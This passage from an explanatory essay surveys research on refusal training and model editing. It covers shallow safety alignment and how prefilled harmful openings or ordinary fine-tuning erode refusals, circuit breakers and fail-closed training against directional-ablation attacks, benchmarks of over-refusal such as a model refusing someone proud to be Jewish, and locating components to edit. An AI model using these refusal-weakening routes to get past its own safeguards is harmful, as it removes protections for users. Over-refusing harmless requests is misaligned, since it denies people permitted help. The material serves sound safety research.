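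In all of these methods, the loss depends only on the text of the answer, so any internal change that produces the right text is acceptable. For that reason, none of them is an internal edit. Some developers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, but they still don't look for the components that caused the failure.

Even so, the effects of refusal training can be fairly concentrated within the model. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reports that the activations of about 5% of neurons could alone restore over 90% of a model's safety performance. Many of these neurons also matter for helpfulness, which needs different activations from them, and this may be why safety training can make a model less useful. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced Llama3-8B's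 harmfulness score from 65.5 to 2.0 by training only the neurons they had linked to safety, which is close to editing the model's internals directly. These neurons held less than 1% of all parameters. They also differed between languages, so if Alder trained its model in English not to discuss its maker, the model might still do so in Finnish.

### Why the first few words matter so much

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the base version of the model, which had no safety training. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the rate for the base version of Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models learn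 from ordinary text that such an apology rarely leads to detailed help, so safety training can achieve a lot by teaching only the apology.

To see whether it had done much more than that, they gave the safety-trained and base models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each token $k$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big)$$

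Here $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point. The KL divergence is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions become more different. It was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones, so safety training had made the model unlikely to start a harmful answer but had done much less to make it stop once it had begun.

The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is

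$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and, once it has started, continues with probability 0.9. The probability of a full harmful answer is then 0.0009, which looks very safe. Training does little to reduce the 0.9, because people who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then change their minds. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuations that would be penalised. Qi and colleagues showed that several known ways of defeating refusals exploit this weakness.

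To train the model on the missing cases, the researchers wrote 256 "safety recovery" examples, in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. Half the time, training used only the refusal, and otherwise it included 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer first. They mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's usual behaviour. Before this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued 42% to 57% of harmful answers already under way, depending on how much had already been written. Afterwards it continued 3% to 5%. Its win rate against an older model on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

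Recovery examples did less well in a later comparison. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) used them as a baseline on five models. The examples reduced the average attack success rate in Gemma2-9B only from 47.5% to 39.6%. They worked much better against attacks in Llama3-8B, but that model then answered only 26% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, down from 98%. Coalson and Hong were promoting a rival method, but a drop that large is hard to dismiss.

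Changing the order of training may also extend its effect further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between tokens 20 and 100, a staged version of DPO suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as much as standard DPO. Deeper training could build on models' ability to detect that an answer is harmful while they are writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal gets stronger as a harmful answer goes on. The signal is much easier to read when the markers that normally open the assistant's turn are inserted again partway through.

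### How ordinary training weakens refusal

When a customer trains Alder's model on insurance questions, the model begins its answer helpfully in every example. That may be enough to make it say "Birch" again, even though the data never mentions Birch and contains no instruction to stop refusing.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on just 100 everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. A Llama model first trained on 256 additional safety examples went from 0% to 85.7%, and one trained on about 10,000 ended at 59.6%.

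This training was fairly rough, since it adjusted every weight and lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. LoRA, a gentler method, seems to delay the loss of refusals more than prevent it, since the rate of harmful answers was only 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often further training on harmless data weakens refusal. They made 138 further-trained versions of eight chat models, mostly with LoRA. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models that were trained on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. Medical exam questions and school maths problems mostly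 left refusal intact, although the maths problems weakened it in one model, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same maths problems substantially weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' tests. The training recipe evidently matters as well as the data, so a developer can't assume a dataset is safe because it contains only maths problems.

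A model might refuse less because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but no longer acts on the difference. Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original model to tell the two kinds of request apart, then applied them unchanged to the later versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 later versions. At the last token before the answer, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, and 87% in the others. The more a version's compliance with harmful requests had risen, the less separation remained. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the probes were less accurate, and some separation was lost even at the last token of the request.

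So the distinction mostly survives the extra training, which instead changes how the model gets from it to an answer. Guo and colleagues place the damage in the final layers. Their main causal evidence is that they restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance by copying the final layer's activations from the model before the extra training into the model after it. But after the final layer, the model only converts these activations into word scores, so copying them nearly copies the answer, wherever the damage began. Cao and colleagues saw the change by halfway through the layers in five of their eight models. Anyone hoping to repair refusal with an internal edit would first need to establish where the damage begins.

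Because the distinction survives further training, a filter that uses a probe may keep working if it reads the end of the request. One that reads the start of the answer may miss many harmful requests. The surviving distinction may also explain why so few examples are needed to restore refusal. In Guo and colleagues' tests, 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after training on 100 everyday instructions, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. A company that lets customers train its model could therefore add a few safety examples at the end and test refusal again.

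It could also limit how far the customer's training moves the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues did this by multiplying each token's influence on training by

$$w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\sigma$ again squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models agree, so $w_t = 1$ and training is normal. Suppose the original model gave a token a probability of 10% and training has raised it to 40%. With $\beta_t = 2$, which the researchers used for tokens 2 to 5, the weight drops to about 0.12 and further change nearly stops. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, used after token 5, it is still 0.93. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, ordinary training raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, and the constrained version raised it to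 3.2% with almost the same quality of summaries. On maths problems the constraint cost more, with 37.4% correct instead of 41.7%.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to make harmful answers hard to continue at any point. Hendrycks, who prefers representation engineering to the study of individual neurons, is one of the co-authors. Their method trains the activations behind harmful text away from their usual course. It uses one set of harmful texts $x_s$ and another of texts $x_r$ on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations and proper refusals. If $r_{\text{orig}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the activations of the original and the changed model, the two losses are

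$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0, \cos(r_{\text{orig}}(x_s), r_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert r_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - r_{\text{new}}(x_r) \rVert_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_s$ therefore turns the activations on harmful text until they have nothing in common with the direction they used to take, and the model can no longer use them to carry on with the answer. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps everything else in place. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimises

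$$\alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\tfrac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

so it begins by concentrating on disruption and ends by giving both goals equal weight. The researchers choose which layers to target, which makes this more like an internal edit than ordinary refusal training is, but they don't identify particular components that cause the harm.

Across ten test conditions, most of them attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and Mistral-7B's from 76.7% to 9.8%. Scores on capability tests fell by less than 1%. Ordinary users would notice the added refusals more than this drop, because Llama-3's refusal rate on real conversations from WildChat rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Cunningham and colleagues tuned their filter to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, though it covered far fewer topics.

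Zou and colleagues also tested a probe that stopped the answer when it detected harm. On five of the conditions, the probe reduced Llama-3's average compliance with harmful requests to 6.8%. Circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%, with about as many false refusals. The probe's result is respectable for a method that leaves the model unchanged, but the tests didn't include attempts to fool the probe.

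*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that circuit breakers protect models less than the original results suggested, including in longer conversations. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) describes a successor that balances safety and general ability better.

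### Giving refusal more than one route

Although several directions in a model's activations contribute to refusal, disabling one is often enough to make the model comply. Coalson and Hong call such a model fail-open, like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out. They want a fail-closed model, which keeps refusing when part of the refusal mechanism stops working.

Their training runs in ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that currently controls refusal, adds it to the list of directions found so far, and removes all of them from the activations while the model trains to refuse harmful requests. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first $k$ directions, an activation $h$ becomes

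$$h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

The model can't use any of its earlier mechanisms, so training has to produce a new one. A second loss, computed without the removal, penalises changes from the model's original predictions on harmless requests.

Harmful compliance averaged 1.6% across five models and six kinds of attack. The best of the four rival methods, which trains models to resist disturbances to their activations, reached 2.1%, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Results were worse in some cases, such as one kind of attack that succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B.

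The evidence that refusal had become redundant is more striking. In Llama3-8B, removing all ten learned directions raised harmful compliance only from 0% to 1%. When Coalson and Hong repeated the training but removed only the latest direction in each round, harmful compliance reached 97%. But the model probably doesn't have ten separate mechanisms of the same kind. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests, and the researchers suspect that later rounds produced something that a search for single directions can't detect.

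The extra computation is small compared with a model's original training. Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average, but this figure understates the problem of needless refusals because it combines everyday instructions, nearly all of which the models answered, with 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous. On those 50 questions, the average share answered across the five models fell from 92.4% to 79.6%.

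Fail-closed training also makes refusal harder to edit, because it deliberately creates extra routes that let refusal survive an internal edit. This should help against steering meant to weaken refusal, but a developer who wants to correct a mistaken refusal may have to find every route that produces it.

### Measuring needless refusals

Over-refusal is when a model declines a harmless request. It resembles a filter's false positive, but it comes from the model itself, so changing a filter's threshold won't help. Users of Claude Fable 5.1 can run into either, and Anthropic assesses the two separately.

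Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look risky. XSTest, the source of Coalson and Hong's 50 questions, pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and OR-Bench collects harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used these and two other benchmarks to test 21 open models, with other language models judging the answers. They measured

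$$\text{ORR} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless prompt}), \qquad \text{HCR} = P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{harmful prompt})$$

The two rates were almost uncorrelated across models ($r = -0.032$). On OR-Bench the models differed widely:

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Answers harmful prompts unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
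| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Airavata refuses two in five harmless prompts and is still unsafe, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. Qwen does well on both safety and avoiding needless refusals. But the models differ in much besides safety training, so Qwen's results don't show that a developer can make a given model refuse more harmful prompts without also making it refuse more harmless ones. Circuit breakers and fail-closed training both increased needless refusals in most of the models tested.

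Particular words seem to trigger many of the mistaken refusals. Llama-3-8B refused to answer someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might be discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *HealMed* (2026) put ordinary medical questions to four commercial models and found overall refusal rates below 0.5%. GPT-4o refused none in English but 2% in Zulu, a difference that an English-only test would miss. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests biology requests with 47 sets of three matched prompts at different levels of risk, because a raw refusal rate counts refusals of dangerous and harmless requests equally. In Anthropic's coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused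 more harmless ones.

Part of the problem is that refusal training asks a model to choose between helping fully and not helping at all. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show OpenAI's o3 giving full details in response to one technical request and refusing another that asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded each answer with

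$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the answer is and $s$ is how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer with $s = 0$ earns nothing, however helpful it is. A curt refusal might earn 0.1, and a safe answer that explains the general principles but leaves out the dangerous details might earn 0.6 (both figures are made up). The model therefore has a reason to look for the most useful answer that the policy allows.

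OpenAI tested the new reward on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, using two models that differed only in their safety training. The reward made answers to dual-use requests safer, left safety on clearly malicious requests about the same, and made the model more helpful overall.

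## How is the responsible component found, and does finding it show where to edit?

An internal edit requires someone to choose which weights to change, whereas refusal training, such as OpenAI's reward for safe answers, leaves that choice to the training process. Researchers have good ways of finding components that affect an answer, but a team that tested this directly in 2023 found almost no connection between how much a component affects an answer and how well editing it works. Much early work on editing had assumed that the components that affect an answer were also the right ones to change.

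### Restoring one activation at a time

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the answer changes. Causal tracing is a version in which the second run uses a damaged copy of the same prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates causal tracing on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, using the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

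1. Run the model normally and save its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite the activation at one position and layer with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how much of the probability comes back, then do the same for every other position and layer.

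If $s$ is the subject (the Space Needle), $r$ the rest of the prompt, $o$ the right answer and $v_{t,\ell}$ the saved activation at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, then

$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

A large effect means this activation holds enough information for the rest of the model to finish the answer. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers together (Hase and colleagues mostly used five), so tracing identifies a range of layers rather than a single one. Tracing has helped show that MLPs in the early and middle layers play a large part in recalling facts, particularly at the last token of the subject's name.

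Ablation is the reverse of restoring an activation. It sets a component's output to zero in a normal run to test whether the model needs that component, whereas restoring an activation tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back. The two tests can disagree because other components can compensate for the ablated one, an effect called self-repair, which makes an important component look unimportant.

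Both tests need a separate run for each component, which gets expensive in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a cheaper estimate for the initial screening. If $F$ is the score of the answer and $o$ is now the output of some component, then

$$F(o + \Delta o) \approx F(o) + \nabla_o F^\top \Delta o$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient $\nabla_o F$ for all components. Attribution patching uses this gradient to estimate the effect of patching each component, and researchers can then check the most promising ones by patching them. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and setting a component to zero may be a large change.

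### Reading a component's contribution as words or features

Another approach is to ask which words a component makes more likely. The logit lens takes $W_U$, the matrix that turns the model's final vector into word scores, and applies it to a vector $z$ from partway through the model:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z W_U)$$

This projection also works on what a single head or neuron adds, so it could help Alder's researchers find a neuron that promotes "Birch". *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) used this kind of projection to find vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts, and reported that ablating them removed the associated knowledge.

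The logit lens treats an early vector as if no layers came after it. The Jacobian lens, a refinement from 2026, approximates the effect of the later layers with a matrix $J_\ell$ and gives each token its own direction at each layer:

$$v_\ell(\text{tok}) = \text{normalize}(J_\ell^\top W_U[\text{tok}])$$

A component that writes along this direction pushes the model towards producing that token, as far as the approximation holds.

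Sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of directions that disappointed Google DeepMind's team, give researchers another set of candidates. For a residual-stream vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$a = \sigma(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = a W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$. The first term makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ accurate, and the second keeps most entries of $a$ at or near zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature, and $a_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active. If one feature is active whenever the text concerns Birch, Alder's researchers can set its $a_j$ to zero and see whether the model still gives the wrong name. Without that experiment they would know only that the feature and the name occur together. And anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is invisible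 to this method.

These searches sometimes find a small set of responsible components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some capabilities depend on small sets of attention heads and are lost when those heads are ablated.

### Tracing barely predicts where an edit will work

To find out whether tracing shows where to edit, Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false answer. They edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes one matrix in one MLP layer, and tried it at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how far it moved the model towards the false answer:

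$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

If edits work best where the fact is stored, the score should be high at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the score and the tracing effect was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

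That comparison is not quite a fair test of tracing. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from its poor results there, leaving little for tracing to explain. But high scores at nearly every layer also count against the idea that a fact must be edited in one particular place. Tracing located many of the facts well outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked.

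Hase and colleagues then tested editing tasks where tracing seemed more likely to show which layer to edit. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it had produced for the noisy subject. They also trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which is the task most similar to tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2%. The link was strongest in the task most similar to tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

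The conclusion also held for another model, another dataset, and a localisation method that zeroes activations. These results cover only short factual prompts in English and models no larger than GPT-J, which is small by current standards.

Later work found a similar problem. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced recall of the Eiffel Tower's location using three wordings, and the peak was at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording, which makes it hard to pick one layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with large tracing effects were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98), but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models,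 so the mismatch wasn't specific to tracing. These correlations use averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared results fact by fact. Tracing may therefore help to choose a reasonable range of layers for a given model, even if it helps little in choosing where to edit a particular fact.

### Why the place that carries a fact need not be the place to change it

Tracing measures activations, but an edit like ROME changes weights. The MLP output that brings back "Seattle" depends on a vector that earlier layers have shaped, so a large effect at layer 15 doesn't mean layer 15's weights are the source of the fact.

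Because layers add to a shared vector, an edit to one layer can also outweigh what other layers add. Suppose that layers 10 to 14 of Alder's model add 6 points to the score of "Birch", and that "Alder" has 1 point. An edit at layer 5 that adds 8 points to "Alder" will put the right name ahead by 9 points to 6, without changing the weights in layers 10 to 14. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers around badly damages a model.

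Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) provide some support by examining where edits took effect in edited models. Attention in the middle and late layers mostly promoted the new answer. Attention and MLPs together suppressed the original fact, which suggests that the edits had not erased it.

This matters more for durability than the correlation does. An edit that outweighs the old answer appears fully successful as long as people ask the question in the usual way. If another wording or further training weakens the new contribution, the old one is still present and can determine the output again. The rewrite score doesn't show whether an edit removed the source of the old answer or only outweighed it.

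### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation does help if researchers look for the components that first supply the information. When a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, early MLP layers add information about the sport to the vector at the athlete's name, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Tracing and attribution patching measure effects on the final answer, so they tend to pick out these later components. But several extraction mechanisms can draw on the same stored information. If an edit blocks one of them, the model may use another when the question is worded differently.

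To find the lookup stage for sports, the researchers trained probes at each layer to predict an athlete's sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Probes couldn't do this for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories, so they used path patching, which tests the effect of one component on another. They first found the components that wrote the answer directly, then the MLPs that most influenced the answer through those components.

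They then trained only the chosen components, using one loss for the new answer and others to preserve the model's handling of unrelated facts and ordinary text. For comparison, they also trained components selected by tracing or attribution patching, random components, all MLPs, and the whole model. The localised sets had the same number of trainable weights. One task was to make the models forget every basketball player's sport. The table shows how often the models still answered correctly and how they scored on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

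| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching appeared to work perfectly on the original prompt but failed badly in multiple choice. The lookup edit did best, but its lead over training the whole model was modest, and both were already below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. Reassigning 16 or 64 athletes to a wrong sport was a harder task and separated the methods more clearly. Only the lookup edits carried over to multiple choice to any useful degree, beating the alternatives by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer.

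The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the reassigned athletes and tested them on the other half. With tracing-based edits, up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back, compared with about 20% for lookup edits. But edits that trained the whole model, all MLPs or even random components held up about as well as the lookup edits on this test. On CounterFact, no more than 7% came back with any method, so that test didn't distinguish between the methods.

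The result therefore partly shows that choosing components badly can be worse than not choosing at all. For 16 CounterFact edits, attribution patching selected components that contained 60% of the extraction MLPs' weights but only 9% of the lookup weights, which fits the proposed explanation well. It is less clear how much detailed understanding the better edits required. The sports lookup layers were all early MLPs, and Hase and colleagues had already found early-to-middle MLPs to be a good default. *Mechanistic Unlearning* compares its choice with random MLPs and all MLPs, but not with a baseline that simply trains the early ones.

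Work on other kinds of model has begun to separate finding the responsible component from knowing where to edit. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), a paper on removing people's identities from models that process images and text, adds a test that transplants weights to see whether a layer stores something an edit can change. The layers it selected were important for removing the intended identities without removing others.

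### Experiments with facts planted in known weights

In an ordinary model nobody knows for certain where a fact is stored, so it is hard to tell whether a localisation method has found it. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people, in six groups, and let each group's details change only its own 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to remove three groups' details with several methods and checked which weights changed.

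Precision here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen weight from the right set higher, as a target for change, than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, reached 0.515. SimNPO doesn't try to localise anything, and the two existing methods that do were no better. A comparison method that was given the right weights reached 0.915.

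The comparison method also removed the targeted information more thoroughly. The edited model reproduced 1.6% of the tokens in the targeted email addresses, against 17.7% with SimNPO and 63.2% with AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME. After further training on other people's details, it also leaked the fewest targeted addresses, though SimNPO did equally well on numerical details such as phone numbers. These results are encouraging for precise edits, but the methods also used different training objectives, so the improvement can't all be attributed to location.

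Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, isolated the effect of location better and got the opposite result. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on facts about fictional authors, and confined the facts they would later remove to a random 10% of the MLPs' value vectors, the $v_j$ that neurons add to the residual stream. They then ran each of four unlearning methods twice on each model, once on those vectors and once on a different random 10%. Targeting the vectors that held the facts gave no significant advantage in the trade-off between forgetting those facts and keeping everything else (every p-value was above 0.3).

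They also trained both sets of vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, and the wrong set reproduced them about as well as the right one. So different weights can be adjusted to give nearly the same computation. Three published localisation methods did slightly worse than random selection. On OLMo2, they scored between 0.508 and 0.542 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, compared with 0.582 for random selection.

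The two studies may be compatible. Lee and colleagues measured how well the models forgot and what else they lost, but didn't retrain them to see whether the facts returned. The right location may matter little for making an answer disappear and more for keeping it from coming back, which is roughly what *Mechanistic Unlearning* suggests. A good test would vary only the location, as Lee and colleagues did, and then train the models further. The result still might not apply to ordinary models, because normal training doesn't confine a fact to weights chosen beforehand.

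### When "Qwen" becomes "Alibaba"

In *From Latents to Wires*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address a problem much like Alder's. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, usually gives its own name when asked plainly who it is, but certain prompts reliably make it claim to be Claude. The researchers wanted to remove these claims by closing components, which means setting their outputs to zero wherever they occur.

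One round of closing components was rarely enough. When Jin and colleagues closed the components behind the answer "Qwen" in Qwen3.5-4B, the model answered "Alibaba", the company that makes it. The components behind "Alibaba" had not been the obvious ones to close while the model still answered "Qwen". The researchers therefore use each surviving claim to decide where to look next.

Each round begins with a set of test prompts. Another language model judges whether the claim still appears and picks out the earliest token that commits the answer to it. The Jacobian lens then scores each component $c$ by how much more it pushes towards that token here than in comparable answers $R$ without the claim:

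$$\delta_c = \langle \Delta h_c, v_\ell(\text{tok}) \rangle - \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \langle \Delta h_c^{(r)}, v_\ell(\text{tok}) \rangle$$

where $\Delta h_c$ is what the component adds to the residual stream. Without the subtraction, the search would also pick components that push towards the token whatever the text is about. It tries the highest-scoring candidates separately, and closes a candidate if that fixes at least one failing prompt without increasing the total number of failures. It can also close one that clearly weakens the token without causing a new failure. The search starts in the late layers and works backwards until no test prompt produces the claim.

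By then it has usually closed more than it needs to, because it tested the candidates separately and then closed them together. A second stage reopens the components with the lowest scores, as many as it can without bringing back the claim or lowering the model's results on ten general tasks. In the three runs that targeted identity, the search went as follows (IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions):

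| Model and claim | Rounds of closing | Components closed | Still closed after reopening | IFEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, "Qwen" or "Alibaba" | 41 | 115 | 38 | 82.1%, 79.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, "Claude" | 18 | 23 | 4 | 78.0%, 78.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash with reasoning, "Llama" | 2 | 7 | 6 | 86.5%, 86.7% |

Six more runs targeted what the models said about their training cutoff or how much text they can handle. All nine runs removed the claim from the models' answers to every test prompt and to the prompts the search had not used.

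Nine out of nine is impressive, but each run had only three unused prompts. A model that still made the claim 30% of the time would pass all three about a third of the time if the prompts were independent ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). Closing components also can't replace the wrong answer with the right one. If GLM stopped claiming to be Claude but named another company's product, that counted as a success, though it wouldn't satisfy Alder.

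Jin and colleagues' method is also in some tension with *Mechanistic Unlearning*. It starts near the output and looks for the components that push the model to say a word. Guo, Syed and colleagues would expect edits to those components to leave the underlying information available to other mechanisms. The change from "Qwen" to "Alibaba" looks like an example. Repeating the search deals with the mechanisms that the test prompts expose. The tests didn't include further training, so they don't show whether the old identity would return once a customer adapted the model.

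In a controlled experiment, Jin and colleagues measured how much harder a behaviour is to remove when several routes can produce it. They first planted an artificial behaviour in eight neurons of one layer in Qwen3.5-4B. The search removed it by closing nine components, then reopened all but one. They next planted the same behaviour along three routes, in layers 10, 20 and 30, and trained each route to work alone or with the others. This time the search closed 315 components, including only 7 of the 24 planted neurons, then reopened all but 148. The behaviour was gone, but the model's IFEval score had dropped from 79.5% to 64.5%.

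### Can researchers find the cause, and is it the only one?

Two of the four premises behind durable edits were that researchers can find the cause of a failure and that the model has no other route to that failure. Researchers can now fairly routinely find components that affect an answer. Finding the ones to change is harder, and tracing, the best-known method, helps little. The strongest support for the first premise comes from the lookup edits, which depended on a detailed account of how models recall facts. No comparable account exists for most failures a developer would want to fix. As *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out, most editing research deals with facts because they are easy to define and test, and it is an open question whether other things a model learns follow the same pattern. Unlike a fact, a habit of flattery has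 no single subject to trace and no single right answer to restore.

The premise that no other route exists is weaker. It failed even for something as simple as a model's name, and Lee and colleagues got the same results by changing quite different weights. A more realistic requirement is that the other routes are few enough to find and close without much damage. Qwen's name met this requirement, with only slight damage. The behaviour with three planted routes didn't, although closing one neuron had been enough to remove the same behaviour.

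Having to search for the routes also removes some of an edit's supposed advantage over a filter. The search stops when its test prompts no longer produce the failure, so it depends on someone choosing the right prompts, much as a filter depends on its training examples. An edit can still generalise beyond those prompts, as the lookup edits did when they carried over to multiple-choice questions. But Alder couldn't assume that the edit had generalised just because "Birch" had disappeared, and would have to test the edited model on kinds of question not used in the search.

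## How are weights edited, and do the edits carry over to new wording and related facts?

The best-known weight edits write a new answer into one of the model's MLP matrices. Unlike switching off components, this can make Alder's model output "Alder" instead of "Birch". The edits work best on questions close to the one used to make them.

### A matrix that works like a memory

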